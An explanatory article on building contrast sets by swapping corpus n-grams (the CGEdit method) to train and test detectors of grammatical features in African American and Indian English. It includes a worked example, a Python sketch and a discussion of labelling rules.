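# Contrast sets built by swapping n-grams: testing whether language models detect grammatical features, and checking the labels

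## Grammatical features, minimal pairs and contrast sets

A contrast set is a small group of nearly identical sentences, some of which contain a given grammatical feature and some of which do not. Linguists and computer scientists use such sets to train programs that find the feature in text, and to test whether a language model can tell which sentences contain it. Because writing the sentences by hand takes time, Masis, Neal and colleagues (2022) proposed a faster method in *Corpus-Guided Contrast Sets for Morphosyntactic Feature Detection in Low-Resource English Varieties*. They took a sentence that contains the feature, replaced a short run of its words with a similar run that is frequent in a large body of text, and had a person sort and label the results. One of their starting sentences was "He on the five dollar bill", where mainstream American English would have "He is" or "He's".

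A language model is a program that gives strings of text a probability. It works on subtokens, the pieces into which it splits its input. A common word is usually one subtoken, while a rarer one such as "finna" (roughly "about to") may come out as two or three. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or subtokens. Counting in words, "He on the five dollar bill" contains four 3-grams: "He on the", "on the five", "the five dollar" and "five dollar bill". Engineers once built whole language models out of n-gram counts. A 3-gram model estimates how likely "five" is after "on the" by a simple division:

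$$P(\text{five} \mid \text{on the}) = \frac{\text{count of "on the five"}}{\text{count of "on the"}}$$

Such a model can use only the last two words, so when it reaches "five" it has no record of whether the sentence had a verb. The neural models that replaced it can use the whole sentence. Contrast sets are one way to test whether they use that context to learn grammar.

### Features with rules of their own

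A grammatical feature is a construction that a sentence either contains or lacks. Two examples come from African American English (AAE), a variety that many African Americans grow up speaking. The zero copula is the omission of a form of "be" between a subject and its predicate, as in "He on the five dollar bill". Habitual "be" is an uninflected "be" that marks something as recurring. For example, "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, not that she is singing now.

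Neither construction is an error. Linguists have treated AAE as a rule-governed system since William Labov's work of the 1960s and 1970s, according to De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*. For example, the zero copula replaces only present-tense "is" and "are", and only where mainstream English would allow a contraction, according to Mojarad and Tang (2026) in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*. Mainstream English allows "He's on the five dollar bill", so AAE speakers can say "He on the five dollar bill". It doesn't allow "what color he's", so AAE speakers keep the verb in "Couldn't nobody say what color he is". In *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes*, Pullum lists ten conditions under which the copula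 has to stay. One is that AAE speakers do not drop "am" in the first person, even though "I'm" is a normal contraction. Russian, Arabic and Hungarian have comparable rules for leaving the verb out.

The restrictions on habitual "be" depend on meaning. APiCS Online's *Survey chapter* on African American English (AAE) gives the sentence "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands", which is acceptable because the arrangement recurs from church to church. The sentence is unacceptable with a single pool as its subject, because that pool's location is fixed. People who don't know the variety get this wrong. Pullum discusses a newspaper column in which an invented cab driver says "I be sayin' hello" about a greeting he is giving at that moment. An AAE speaker would say "I'm sayin' hello".

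The word form alone also does not show whether a sentence contains habitual "be". Santiago, Martin and colleagues point out in *Disambiguation of morpho-syntactic features of African American English* that habitual "be" looks the same as every other uninflected "be". A search for the word therefore returns non-habitual uses such as "You got to be strong" along with habitual ones such as "Sue be singing". A word search cannot find the zero copula, because the copula is absent.

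### From the pair to the set

The idea of a minimal pair comes from the study of speech sounds. "Pat" and "bat" differ in one sound and mean different things, so *p* and *b* must be distinct sounds in English. In grammar, a minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect and have opposite labels.

The labels in a minimal pair mean different things in different studies. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), a large English benchmark, pairs "The cats annoy Tim" with "The cats annoys Tim" and labels them "acceptable" and "unacceptable". *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features* (Demszky, Sharma and colleagues, 2020), which covers Indian English, pairs "chair is black" with "the chair is black" and labels each sentence by whether it omits an article, so "chair is black" is the positive example and "the chair is black" is the negative.

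The negative example in such a pair is more useful if it has a place where the feature could have occurred. "He is on the five dollar bill" is a useful negative for the zero copula because it includes "is" where a speaker could have left it out. "The dog barked" also lacks a zero copula, but it has no place where a copula could have been dropped, so a program learns little from it. Demszky and colleagues make this point using Labov's term "envelope of variation", which means the range of places where a speaker could have used the feature.

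Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, extended the minimal pair to a set to address a problem with the usual way of making test data. Researchers usually split one collection of examples at random into training and test data, so any accidental pattern in the collection appears in both. Their example is SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other or contradicts it. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" are common in the contradictions but almost never occur in the pairs where one sentence follows from the other, so a model can raise its score by detecting those words. The same could easily happen with the zero copula if all the positives came from recorded conversation and all the negatives from newspapers, because a program could then separate them by vocabulary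 alone.

Filling every gap of this kind is hopeless, so Gardner and colleagues fill in the neighbourhood of individual examples. Let *x* be an original sentence, *d* a measure of distance between sentences, and ε a threshold. Around *x* lies a region of close variants *x′*, each with its correct label *y′*:

$$\{(x', y') \mid d(x, x') < \varepsilon\}$$

A contrast set *C(x)* is any sample from that region, usually one in which the labels differ from the label of *x*. Take "He on the five dollar bill" as *x*, and let *d* be the number of words inserted or deleted:

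| Sentence | Distance from *x* | Zero copula |
|---|---|---|
| He on the five dollar bill | 0 | present |
| He on the five dollar | 1 | present |
| He is on the five dollar bill | 1 | absent |
| on the five dollar bill | 1 | absent |

Several simple rules fail here. "Contains *on the five dollar*" accepts all four sentences, "begins with *He*" wrongly accepts the third, and "has no form of *be*" wrongly accepts the fourth. But a rule that looks for the string "He on" classifies all four correctly, even though it doesn't capture the zero copula in general. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge more broadly that a contrast set can show that a model is wrong near *x* but can't show that it is right.

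In practice, Gardner and colleagues relied on experts, rather than computing *d*, to judge which edits were small and which changed the label. They advised against automating this, because a rule that reliably changes a sentence's label would need a program that can already do the task. Masis and colleagues get around this objection by having a program propose edits for a person to judge. They also train on their contrast sets, as Demszky and colleagues did before them, whereas Gardner and colleagues used theirs only for testing.

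One of the ten datasets that Gardner and colleagues edited concerned grammar. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase starting at "with" modifies "talks", but if the ending is changed to "with great urgency", it modifies "demanded". The parser they tested, a program that works out which words depend on which, had scored 95.7 percent on a standard test, but it got both versions of a sentence right only 17.3 percent of the time. There were only two sensible attachments, so the parser must mostly have attached the phrase to the same word whatever followed "with".

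Models from 2020 scored lower on the edited examples in all ten collections, by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. The researchers tested themselves on four of the collections and lost only 0.4 to 6.8 points, which mostly rules out the explanation that the edited examples were simply harder. The evidence is weaker for Quoref, a reading test, where people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so some of that model's drop may well reflect harder or noisier questions.

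Contrast sets are easily confused with adversarial examples, which also involve small edits. An adversarial edit changes the model's answer but not the correct label. For example, if someone misspells "dollar" in a sentence with a zero copula, the zero copula is still there, but the detector no longer finds it. In a contrast set, the edit typically changes the correct label, and the error to look for is the model keeping its old answer. Adversarial examples also target the weaknesses of a particular model, whereas Gardner and colleagues want people to edit contrast sets with no model in the loop, so that the sets do not reflect one system's quirks.

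### Presence is not acceptability

Whether a sentence contains a feature and whether speakers find it acceptable are separate questions, and it is easy to slide from one to the other, since minimal pairs serve for both. Four short sentences cover the combinations:

| | Acceptable in AAE or mainstream English | Acceptable in neither |
|---|---|---|
| Zero copula present | He on the five dollar bill | I your puppet |
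| Zero copula absent | He is on the five dollar bill | on the other five dollar |

A set published by Masis and colleagues includes "On the other five dollar", which has no subject or verb and is not well formed as a full sentence in any variety of English. They still correctly label it a negative, because it does not contain a zero copula. Pullum gives the example that AAE speakers cannot drop the "'m" from the song line "I'm your puppet" to make "I your puppet".

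That last cell depends on how one defines the feature. Masis and colleagues require a noun phrase directly followed by a predicate, with no copula, and "I your puppet" meets that description. If the definition also included Pullum's ten conditions, the sentence would count only as a failed attempt at a zero copula. Either definition is defensible, but whoever labels the sentences has to choose one beforehand.

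Native speakers also disagree about acceptability, which comes in degrees, as Tang and Qu (2026) note in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*. Whether a feature is present is closer to a yes-or-no matter, though not perfectly so. When one of Demszky's co-authors independently relabelled a tenth of their examples, agreement was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give.

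Confusing acceptability with feature detection is harmful when the feature belongs to a dialect. BLiMP's sentences are in mainstream American English, and a model earns a point by giving the acceptable sentence of a pair the higher probability. Applying the same procedure to "He is on the five dollar bill" and "He on the five dollar bill" would require someone to label one of them unacceptable. If that is the second sentence, which is African American English (AAE), the benchmark rewards a model for treating the dialect's grammar as a mistake, and it still doesn't test whether the model can recognise a zero copula.

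There is some evidence that a model can be good at detecting AAE features yet use them less often than human speakers do. De Timmerman and colleagues had several systems look for five AAE features in 100 stretches of recorded conversation. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on did best, with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms, at most 1) of 0.91, against 0.73 for the classifier that Masis and colleagues had released. When the researchers asked it to continue the same conversations, it produced the least AAE of the three model set-ups they compared. Only 5.0 percent of its turns contained any of the five features, against 14 percent of the human speakers' actual turns. The size of this gap is uncertain because the human figure is based on only 100 turns and the researchers used the weaker classifier to count the features.

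The people who build these sets divide roughly into those who test for a feature's presence and those who test acceptability. Sociolinguists need presence, because they study how often different groups of speakers use a feature. Counting by hand limits how much data they can cover. Three earlier studies that Masis and colleagues re-ran by machine had covered 150, 14,506 and 18,553 of the 152,069 utterances in a corpus. Search patterns help little, since Demszky and colleagues could write workable ones for only five of their 22 features. Using trained detectors, Masis, Eggleston and colleagues measured 18 features across 224 million tweets in *Investigating Morphosyntactic Variation in African American English on Twitter*, and found AAE use especially high in the rural South. Researchers who want to know what language models have learned about grammar mostly work with acceptability. Their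 pairs now cover more than a hundred languages, and new collections are still appearing, such as *BLiMP-RO* (2026), which tests 50 phenomena of Romanian.

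## Generating candidate sentences by swapping n-grams

Masis and colleagues call their method CGEdit, short for corpus-guided edits. The program that proposes the edited sentences needs no training and takes about thirty lines of code. Before running it, the user has to decide what counts as the feature, which sentences to start from and which body of text to take counts from.

### Conditions, seeds and corpus

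For the zero copula, Masis and colleagues require a noun phrase immediately followed by a predicate, with no copula. The predicate can be a place, an adjective phrase, a noun phrase or an "-ing" verb. Lecture slides on AAE from CSLI Publications (2003) give an example of each: "Chris at home", "We angry with you", "You a genius" and "They askin for help". The "-ing" case requires a decision about whether to count it, because the missing "are" is a helping verb and not a copula in the narrow sense. Mojarad and Tang count both kinds of omission as a null copula, their name for the zero copula, but code them separately.

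The slides also give Labov's explanation that AAE speakers contract the verb first and then delete what is left, so they omit it only where they could have contracted it. This rules out "You got to good", because "You got to be good" has no contracted form. Masis and colleagues leave this restriction out of their conditions. The omission does little harm when a person writes clear examples by hand, but swapping words can easily produce a string that meets the conditions and that no speaker would use.

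The program starts from example sentences called seeds. Masis and colleagues used five per feature, or 135 in all. They wrote the seeds for their 17 AAE features themselves and took those for ten Indian English features from Demszky and colleagues. They give no rules for choosing seeds, but variety matters because a candidate (a generated sentence that nobody has yet filtered or labelled) keeps most of its seed's words. Five seeds like "Chris at home" would therefore lead to a set in which almost every zero copula comes before a preposition.

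The target corpus supplies the n-gram counts, and it is also the text in which the researchers later want to find the feature. Masis and colleagues had three:

- 21,759 utterances of conversation in Indian English
- 152,069 utterances from CORAAL, a collection of interviews with AAE speakers
- 148,018 utterances from narratives of formerly enslaved people, which the Federal Writers' Project collected between 1936 and 1938

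The counting step needs no labels, but it does need transcripts that preserve the speakers' grammar. According to Mojarad and Tang, CORAAL's transcribers leave out the copula when the speaker does, although they write "west" even when the speaker says "wes'". If they had added the missing verb, the corpus would contain no n-grams like "He beating on the", which probably produced one of the candidates below.

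How CORAAL divides speech also affects the counts. Its transcribers start a new utterance at every pause of about 60 to 70 milliseconds, so an utterance can be half a sentence or run from one sentence into the next. Mojarad and Tang quote one that contains "a line of some sort. And then she call your name". If the program ignores the full stop, it counts "sort And then" as a 3-gram.

The size of the corpus matters too. The Indian English corpus has a seventh as many utterances as CORAAL. Masis and colleagues suggest that the larger number of n-grams in the AAE corpora may be one reason their detectors did better on AAE.

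### The algorithm

Write the seed as a sequence of subtokens $(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_m)$. The program then works as follows:

1. Take each overlapping 3-gram $t = (x_i, x_{i+1}, x_{i+2})$ of the seed.
2. For each *n* in {2, 3, 4}, find the three most frequent n-grams *t′* in the corpus whose set of subtokens differs from that of *t* by at most one.
3. Put each *t′* in the place of *t* and leave the rest of the seed as it is. The result is a candidate.
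4. Shuffle the candidates and give them to a person to filter and label.

The length of *t′* determines the kind of change. Masis and colleagues illustrate this with the 3-gram "He on the" in "He on the five dollar bill". Replacing it with the 2-gram "on the" deletes a word, giving "on the five dollar bill". The 3-gram "was on the" substitutes a word, giving "was on the five dollar bill", and the 4-gram "He was on the" inserts one, giving "He was on the five dollar bill". A replacement 3-gram can also contain the same words in a different order.

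The code repository of Masis, Neal and colleagues contains the finished training sets and the scripts for training and evaluating the detector, but it lists no script for generating candidates. Anyone who wants to apply the method to a new feature has to write that part from the description in the paper's appendix. In Python it could look like this:

```python
import random
from collections import Counter

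def count_ngrams(utterances):
    counts = {2: Counter(), 3: Counter(), 4: Counter()}
    for u in utterances:              # u is a list of subtokens
        for n in counts:
            for i in range(len(u) - n + 1):
                counts[n][tuple(u[i:i+n])] += 1
    return counts

def similar(t, t2):
    lost = set(t) - set(t2)
    gained = set(t2) - set(t)
    return len(lost) <= 1 and len(gained) <= 1

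def make_candidates(seed, counts):
    seed = tuple(seed)
    found = set()
    for i in range(len(seed) - 2):
        t = seed[i:i+3]
        for n in (2, 3, 4):
            ranked = [g for g, _ in counts[n].most_common()
                      if similar(t, g)]
            for t2 in ranked[:3]:
                found.add(seed[:i] + t2 + seed[i+3:])
    found.discard(seed)
    found = sorted(found)
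    random.shuffle(found)
    return found
```

The code removes duplicates and any copy of the seed. The appendix mentions neither step, but the candidates printed there include no duplicates or copies of the seed. The test in `similar` is also an interpretation, and the printed list supports it, as shown below.

One open choice is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into subtokens. The natural choice is BERT's, since BERT is the language model that Masis and colleagues later train as a detector. For AAE they used a version of BERT that distinguishes capitals from small letters. If the counts do the same, "He" and "he" are different subtokens, and the run "he was on the" no longer qualifies as a replacement for "He on the". Another open choice is how to break ties. Many 4-grams occur only once or twice in a corpus of this size, so the order in which the program processes them can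 determine which three it uses.

### Seventeen candidates from one seed

The appendix works through a slightly shorter seed than the one in the figures, "He on the five dollar". It has three 3-grams: "He on the", "on the five" and "the five dollar". Masis and colleagues list 17 candidates for it. They do not give the swap behind each one, but comparing a candidate with the seed is enough to work it out, or at least to narrow it down:

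| Candidate | Possible swap | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| He on the five | the five dollar → the five | dollar | |
| on the five dollar | He on the → on the | He | |
| the on five dollar | He on the → the on | He | |
| He on the dollar | on the five → on the; *or* the five dollar → the dollar | five | |
| He the five dollar | He on the → He the; *or* on the five → the five | on | |
| He on five dollar | He on the → He on; *or* on the five → on five; *or* the five dollar → five dollar | the | |
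| He on the last five | the five dollar → the last five | dollar | last |
| He on five dollar bill | the five dollar → five dollar bill | the | bill |
| on the other five dollar | He on the → on the other | He | other |
| was on the five dollar | He on the → was on the | He | was |
| He was on the dollar | on the five → was on the | five | was |
| He on the other dollar | on the five → on the other; *or* the five dollar → the other dollar | five | other |
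| He on the five dollar bill | the five dollar → the five dollar bill | | bill |
| He and five on the dollar | on the five → and five on the | | and |
| He on the five hundred dollar | on the five → on the five hundred; *or* the five dollar → the five hundred dollar | | hundred |
| He was on the five dollar | He on the → He was on the; *or* on the five → was on the five | | was |
| He beating on the five dollar | He on the → He beating on the; *or* on the five → beating on the five | | beating |

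The position of the swap largely determines whether the feature remains. The zero copula in this seed lies between "He" and "on", so every swap that replaces "the five dollar" produces a sentence that still begins with "He on". The program can remove the feature only by replacing "He on the" or "on the five", and even those swaps often leave it in place. Eight of the 17 candidates still begin with "He on".

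One reason to keep seeds short is that many of the swaps in a long seed don't touch the feature. In a talk about the method, Masis and colleagues illustrate habitual "be" with the sentence "I be out at my bus stop every day". Its nine words contain seven 3-grams, five of which do not include "be". Swapping any of those five leaves "I be" intact and changes only words that come after it. This seed would produce many candidates, but probably few that lack the feature.

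The arithmetic of the list does not quite work out. Three 3-grams, three lengths and three n-grams for each length make 27 slots:

$$3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$$

Yet the list has only 17 candidates, and Masis and colleagues do not explain the difference. Overlap accounts for part of it. "The" belongs to all three 3-grams, so the program can delete it in three ways and get "He on five dollar" each time. Similar duplicates explain how the nine 2-gram slots could produce only six different sentences.

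The 3-gram and 4-gram slots are harder to account for. At most seven of the nine 3-gram slots and seven of the nine 4-gram slots can have produced a sentence on the list, so at least four slots produced no sentence on the list. Some may have had no match, because the interviews can't have many 4-grams that contain "the", "five" and "dollar". Others may have returned the seed's own 3-gram, which the rule allows because it permits a difference of zero. But "on the street" would also qualify as a replacement for "He on the", and it very likely occurs somewhere in the 152,069 utterances. The printed list may not be the program's complete output.

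A seed of *m* subtokens has *m* − 2 overlapping 3-grams and so 9(*m* − 2) slots. The bus stop sentence has 63 slots if every word is one subtoken. Masis and colleagues report that a seed typically yields between 10 and 50 candidates.

### Measuring similarity

Masis and colleagues define similarity by the "set difference" between the subtokens of *t* and those of *t′*, which must contain no more than one member. They can't have used the natural implementation, which counts the subtokens that appear in only one of the two n-grams, because it would rule out all six candidates with the same length as the seed. For example, "the five dollar" and "the last five" differ in two subtokens by that count, "dollar" and "last", yet "He on the last five" is on the list.

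The one-sided set difference *A* \ *B* contains the members of *A* that are not in *B*. If *A* is the set of words in "the five dollar" and *B* is the set of words in "the last five", then *A* \ *B* contains only "dollar" and *B* \ *A* contains only "last". Each difference has one member, so the swap is allowed.

The definition doesn't make clear whether the limit applies in one direction or in both, but the list does. Suppose the program limited only what a swap may lose. Then "on the other side" could replace "He on the", since it loses only "He", and it is a far more common phrase than "He beating on the". The list would probably include "on the other side five dollar", and it doesn't. Suppose instead that the program limited only what a swap may gain. Then "in the" could replace "He on the", because "in" is its only new word, and it would easily outrank "the on". But "in the five dollar"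 isn't on the list either. All 17 candidates fit a rule with both limits:

$$|\text{set}(t) \setminus \text{set}(t')| \le 1 \quad \text{and} \quad |\text{set}(t') \setminus \text{set}(t)| \le 1$$

Under this rule, a 2-gram that replaces a 3-gram of three different words must keep two of them, so the swap deletes one word and cannot add a new one.

Comparing sets is quick, but a set has no order and contains each member only once. "And five on the" is therefore as similar to "on the five" as "and on the five" is, even though one of them scrambles the sentence. A speaker restarting a phrase might say "on the on the", which is four words long but contains only two different words, so the program would treat it as "He on the" with "He" deleted.

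Counting subtokens instead of words has another drawback. BERT's tokenizer splits "He's" into "He", an apostrophe and "s", so changing "He on the five dollar" to "He's on the five dollar" adds two subtokens, one more than the rule allows. With this tokenizer, the method therefore can't generate the sentence that a speaker of mainstream English would be most likely to say.

The same limit applies to rare words. If the tokenizer splits "finna" into "fin" and "na", a swap can remove only one of the pieces and may leave half a word behind. The person filtering the candidates has to throw out these fragments.

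### Choosing replacements by frequency

Ranking by frequency helps keep the program from inserting nonsense. Every *t′* is an n-gram that someone in the corpus produced, and short ones usually occur more than once. Masis and colleagues contrast this with random edits, which often produce ungrammatical sentences. In the example, the ranking works well for "the last five" and "the five dollar bill", but less well for "the on".

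The program doesn't check whether the new n-gram fits the words around it. For example, it can produce "He and five on the dollar", which makes no sense even though the 4-gram "and five on the" comes from the corpus and the word pairs at the joins, "He and" and "the dollar", are ordinary. The program could require every 3-gram that crosses a join to occur in the corpus, but if the corpus is small, this would also remove many good sentences, because most of the 3-grams that speakers could produce never occur in it.

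Ranking also excludes uncommon n-grams. "He still on the five dollar" would be a useful positive example and adds only one word to the seed, but the program will not propose it unless "He still on the" or "still on the five" is among the three most frequent matches.

A more serious absence is "He is on the five dollar", which also adds only one word and is the obvious sentence to compare with the seed. None of the 17 candidates contains "is". The three with a form of "be" all have "was". A likely reason is that people in interviews tell stories about the past, and when they use the present tense they mostly contract the verb or leave it out.

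This weakens the negatives for the zero copula in particular. AAE speakers don't omit "was", so "He was on the five dollar" has no place where a zero copula could have occurred. By Demszky and colleagues' standard, "He is on the five dollar" would be the better example. Masis and colleagues do show a sentence of this kind, but as an example of a manually written negative.

The 3-gram window is also too narrow to move a phrase across a sentence, though it can add or delete a word. One of the Indian English features is the topicalized object, where the speaker puts the object first, as in "brothers and sisters you have". The natural negative is "you have brothers and sisters". A single swap can't produce this because all five words change place. For this feature, hand-written negatives gave slightly better detectors than swapped ones.

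### Working without a parser

With a parser, a program could find the subject and the predicate and insert "is" between them. It would propose "He is on the five dollar" whatever the counts were. But getting a correct parse is difficult. Masis and colleagues point out that the grammatical annotation such edits rely on is not easily available for nonstandard varieties. De Timmerman and colleagues cite several studies in which standard tools were consistently worse at labelling parts of speech and parsing on AAE. A parser built to find a verb in every sentence may misanalyse "He on the five dollar" at the point where "is" would be inserted.

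CGEdit avoids the problem because it only counts and compares strings. This makes it practical for field linguists, who need only transcripts and five good examples that they write themselves. Masis and colleagues presented it in October 2022 at a workshop on language technology for field linguistics, and they suggest trying it on other varieties of English and on Arabic, Spanish and African languages. But the program has no information about grammar. Nothing in the code refers to the zero copula, and it runs unchanged for habitual "be" or "finna".

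### Why the negatives should be close to the seed

The code contains no grammar, so it cannot specifically generate sentences that lack the feature. It produces close variants of the seed, some of which happen to break one of the conditions. For example, "On the five dollar" omits the subject, and "He was on the five dollar" adds a copula.

Masis and colleagues want negatives like these, which only just fail to have the feature. They argue that a grammatical feature depends on constraints, such as word order and which words must occur together, and that a sentence that breaks one of them does not contain the feature. If each negative breaks as little as possible, the examples leave less freedom in where a classifier can draw the line between positive and negative. "He was on the five dollar" differs from its seed only by the word "was". "The dog barked" shares only "the" with that seed, so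 a classifier could use almost any difference to tell the two apart.

The swaps are not designed to preserve meaning. "He on the five hundred dollar" is about a different sum of money, and "He on the last five" is hardly about money. Masis and colleagues defend this by citing Noam Chomsky's view that good syntax is largely independent of meaning. They call the violation of syntactic constraints "a useful first step" and leave edits that preserve meaning to others.

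That is reasonable for the zero copula, whose conditions depend only on which words are present and their order. It is less convincing for habitual "be", which speakers use only for things that recur. In their talk, Masis and colleagues show negatives for the bus stop sentence that replace "I be" with "I'm", "I'll be" or "I would be", so they differ from it in form. A single swap can produce only "I would be" if the tokenizer splits contractions. None of the three would help a detector recognise that the invented cab driver's "I be sayin' hello" has the right form for habitual "be" but the wrong meaning.

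Instead of swapping n-grams, one could generate the sentences with a language model specific to the target corpus. Masis and colleagues mention this alternative but did not try it. Such a model could use the whole sentence as context, so it should be less likely to produce "He and five on the dollar", and it could produce "He still on the five dollar" even if "He still on the" never appeared in the corpus.

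The model would have to learn from the target corpus, because a general-purpose model may well drift towards mainstream English, as the systems De Timmerman and colleagues tested did when they continued AAE conversations. But 152,069 short utterances are very little text for training a language model from scratch. Adapting an existing model to the corpus would be more practical, although it might still favour mainstream English somewhat. N-gram counts would reflect mainstream English only as far as the speakers in the corpus use it.

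## Filtering the candidates and assigning labels

The program that swaps n-grams returns candidates without labels, and the type of edit doesn't supply one. Each sentence below has one word fewer or one word more than the seed "He on the five dollar", and the last one also moves "five":

| Edit | Zero copula still there | Zero copula gone | Hard to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a word | He on the dollar | on the five dollar | He the five dollar |
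| Inserts a word | He beating on the five dollar | He was on the five dollar | He and five on the dollar |

Someone who writes a negative example by hand is trying to remove the feature, so they assign the label as they write the sentence. When candidates are made by swapping n-grams, a person has to read each one afterwards to decide its label.

### The CGEdit rules

Masis and colleagues give the labeller these rules:

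- Take the candidates in random order.
- Drop any candidate with an invalid combination of subtokens.
- Accept a positive only if it unambiguously has the feature, and a negative only if it unambiguously lacks it.
- Ungrammatical sentences may stay, whether positive or negative.
- Stop after accepting two positives and three negatives. With the seed, that makes three of each.

They give no reason for the random order, but it matters because the labeller stops early. Without shuffling, the list would begin with swaps of the seed's first 3-gram, and the set could fill up before the labeller reached swaps of any other 3-gram.

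They also don't say what counts as an invalid combination of subtokens. It could mean only pieces that don't form a word, such as half of "finna" joined to whatever comes next, or it could also include whole words that don't go together, such as "the on". The narrower meaning fits better with the rule that ungrammatical sentences may stay, since the wider one would remove many of them.

### Working through the 17 candidates

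The table lists the candidates for "He on the five dollar" in the order Masis and colleagues print them. They labeled the five accepted candidates. The other labels follow from their conditions for the zero copula (a noun phrase, then a predicate, with no copula).

| | Candidate | Label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | He on the last five | positive | accepted |
| 2 | He on the five | positive | accepted |
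| 3 | on the other five dollar | negative | accepted |
| 4 | He on the five hundred dollar | positive | left out |
| 5 | He was on the dollar | negative | accepted |
| 6 | on the five dollar | negative | accepted |
| 7 | the on five dollar | doubtful | left out |
| 8 | He and five on the dollar | doubtful | left out |
| 9 | He was on the five dollar | negative | left out |
| 10 | He on the five dollar bill | positive | left out |
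| 11 | He beating on the five dollar | positive | left out |
| 12 | He on the dollar | positive | left out |
| 13 | He on the other dollar | positive | left out |
| 14 | He on five dollar | positive | left out |
| 15 | He the five dollar | doubtful | left out |
| 16 | He on five dollar bill | positive | left out |
| 17 | was on the five dollar | negative | left out |

The published set therefore has three positives, "He on the five dollar", "He on the last five" and "He on the five". Its three negatives are "on the other five dollar", "He was on the dollar" and "on the five dollar". (All three positives also begin with "He on", which none of the negatives do.)

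Reading down the list in order gives exactly this set. The fourth candidate is a good positive, but the set already had its two positives. The sixth completed the negatives, so the labeller did not need to check the remaining eleven.

One of those eleven was the cleanest negative, "He was on the five dollar", which differs from the seed only by adding "was". The set instead includes "He was on the dollar", which also drops "five", so a classifier could use either word to tell the labels apart. The cleaner sentence was left out by chance. With five clear negatives for three places, a random order leaves out any given one 40 percent of the time.

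The obvious remedy is to read the whole list and choose the closest negatives. Masis and colleagues report that filtering takes 30 to 60 seconds per seed. If that covers about six candidates, reading eleven more would take another minute or two. But stopping early prevents the labeller from picking sentences by taste. A reasonable compromise, which Masis and colleagues don't propose, would be to reserve one negative place for the smallest edit and fill the other two by taking candidates in random order.

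One doubtful candidate is "He the five dollar". It technically meets the conditions, because "the five dollar" is a noun phrase and could be a predicate, like "a genius" in "You a genius". But the missing word could just as well be "on" or "owes" as "is", so it is unclear whether the sentence has the feature, and it should be removed.

"The on five dollar" would be labeled negative because "the" is not a noun phrase by itself, so nothing in the string can serve as a subject. It is less clear whether a string like this belongs in the set, which depends on what counts as an invalid combination. A classifier would probably learn little from it, since speakers rarely produce anything like it.

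"He and five on the dollar" should also be removed, because it is arguably positive under the published conditions. "He and five" has the form of a subject and "on the dollar" the form of a predicate, just as in "He and Chris on the bus". It is the easiest one to mislabel because it makes no sense, so a labeller in a hurry would probably mark it negative.

### Ambiguous cases

Sociolinguists studying the copula also had to decide which cases to exclude. Rickford, Ball and colleagues (1991), in *Rappin on the copula coffin*, studied 1,424 places where speakers in East Palo Alto, California, had used or omitted "is" or "are". They set aside about 2,000 other present-tense cases as "Don't Count", either because they couldn't tell what the speaker had said or because the copula never varies there. Researchers did not all exclude the same cases, which makes their results hard to compare, so Blake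 (1997), in *Defining the envelope of linguistic variation*, proposed a common list of exclusions.

Requiring unambiguous labels also filters the candidates, so the finished set contains few of the hard cases that a detector will have to handle in real speech.

"On the five dollar" is a negative because it has no subject, and the definition requires a noun phrase before the predicate. The rule also gives the right label in real speech. A speaker who answers "Where is he?" with "On the five dollar bill" has left out the subject and the verb together, as speakers of mainstream English also do. One detector that Demszky and colleagues trained wrongly flagged a similar fragment, "Not in the class", as a missing copula.

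When an utterance in a transcript has no subject, the subject may be in the previous utterance, before a pause. Mojarad and Tang assign a feature only to the utterance in which it occurs, even when the sentence continues in the next one. A labeller who follows them should judge each utterance on its own.

Features that consist of a missing word, such as the zero copula, are harder to point to than features marked by a word that is present. De Timmerman and colleagues had language models quote the evidence for each feature they detected. For correctly detected multiple negation, the quotations came from the right speaker's turn 98 to 100 percent of the time. For the zero copula, they did so 59 to 92 percent of the time, depending on the model and prompt. The models also flagged "we was" and "it was four of us" as zero copulas, although both contain "was".

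The prompt told the models to quote the phrase containing the gap. A human labeller can also write in the missing word, as in "He [is] on the last five", though this wouldn't belong in a quotation field. The sentence counts as positive only if the one natural way to fill the gap is with "is" or "are".

That rule is advice and not part of CGEdit, though *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) comes close to it by counting any omission of "be" where standard American English requires the verb. The test excludes "He the five dollar" and "man on the five dollar". A swap could easily produce the second, which may be just a noun phrase with nothing missing.

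"He's sick" and "He sick" are hard to tell apart in fast speech, so Rickford and colleagues set aside cases where the next word begins with an "s" sound. A written candidate such as "He sick" has a clear label, but the n-gram behind it may be a transcriber's guess, so it is sensible to avoid predicates that begin with an "s" sound when writing seeds.

Some words have two uses. In Indian English, "only" can emphasise what comes before it, as in "I was there yesterday only", or have its ordinary meaning, as in "they are only stuck with their books". Demszky and colleagues could not classify "we possess only" by itself. The surrounding conversation showed that the speaker had broken off mid-sentence and that this "only" was the ordinary one.

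AAE has similar pairs. Under the annotation rules in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, "done" counts only when it is an auxiliary marking that an event has ended, as in "you done changed", so "I'm done" is excluded. Every instance of "ain't" counts, so the labeller has nothing to interpret. The definition should therefore specify the word's grammatical function, unless every use counts. If a candidate allows both readings, the CGEdit rule on ambiguity already requires dropping it.

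Truncated or restarted speech can look like a grammatical feature. "His house he is going to college" resembles the Indian English construction in "my brother, he lives in California", but the speaker has started the sentence again. Lost punctuation can have the same effect. Demszky and colleagues found that "Both girls I have never left them alone till now" seemed to have its object at the front, but "Both girls" was a separate sentence in the original transcript. They recommend keeping punctuation where possible.

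The labeller can read the lines before and after a real utterance. A candidate has no such context, so it is best to drop any candidate whose label depends on how the sentence would have continued. "He on the five dollar" can be kept even though it seems to lack "bill", because adding that word would not change the label.

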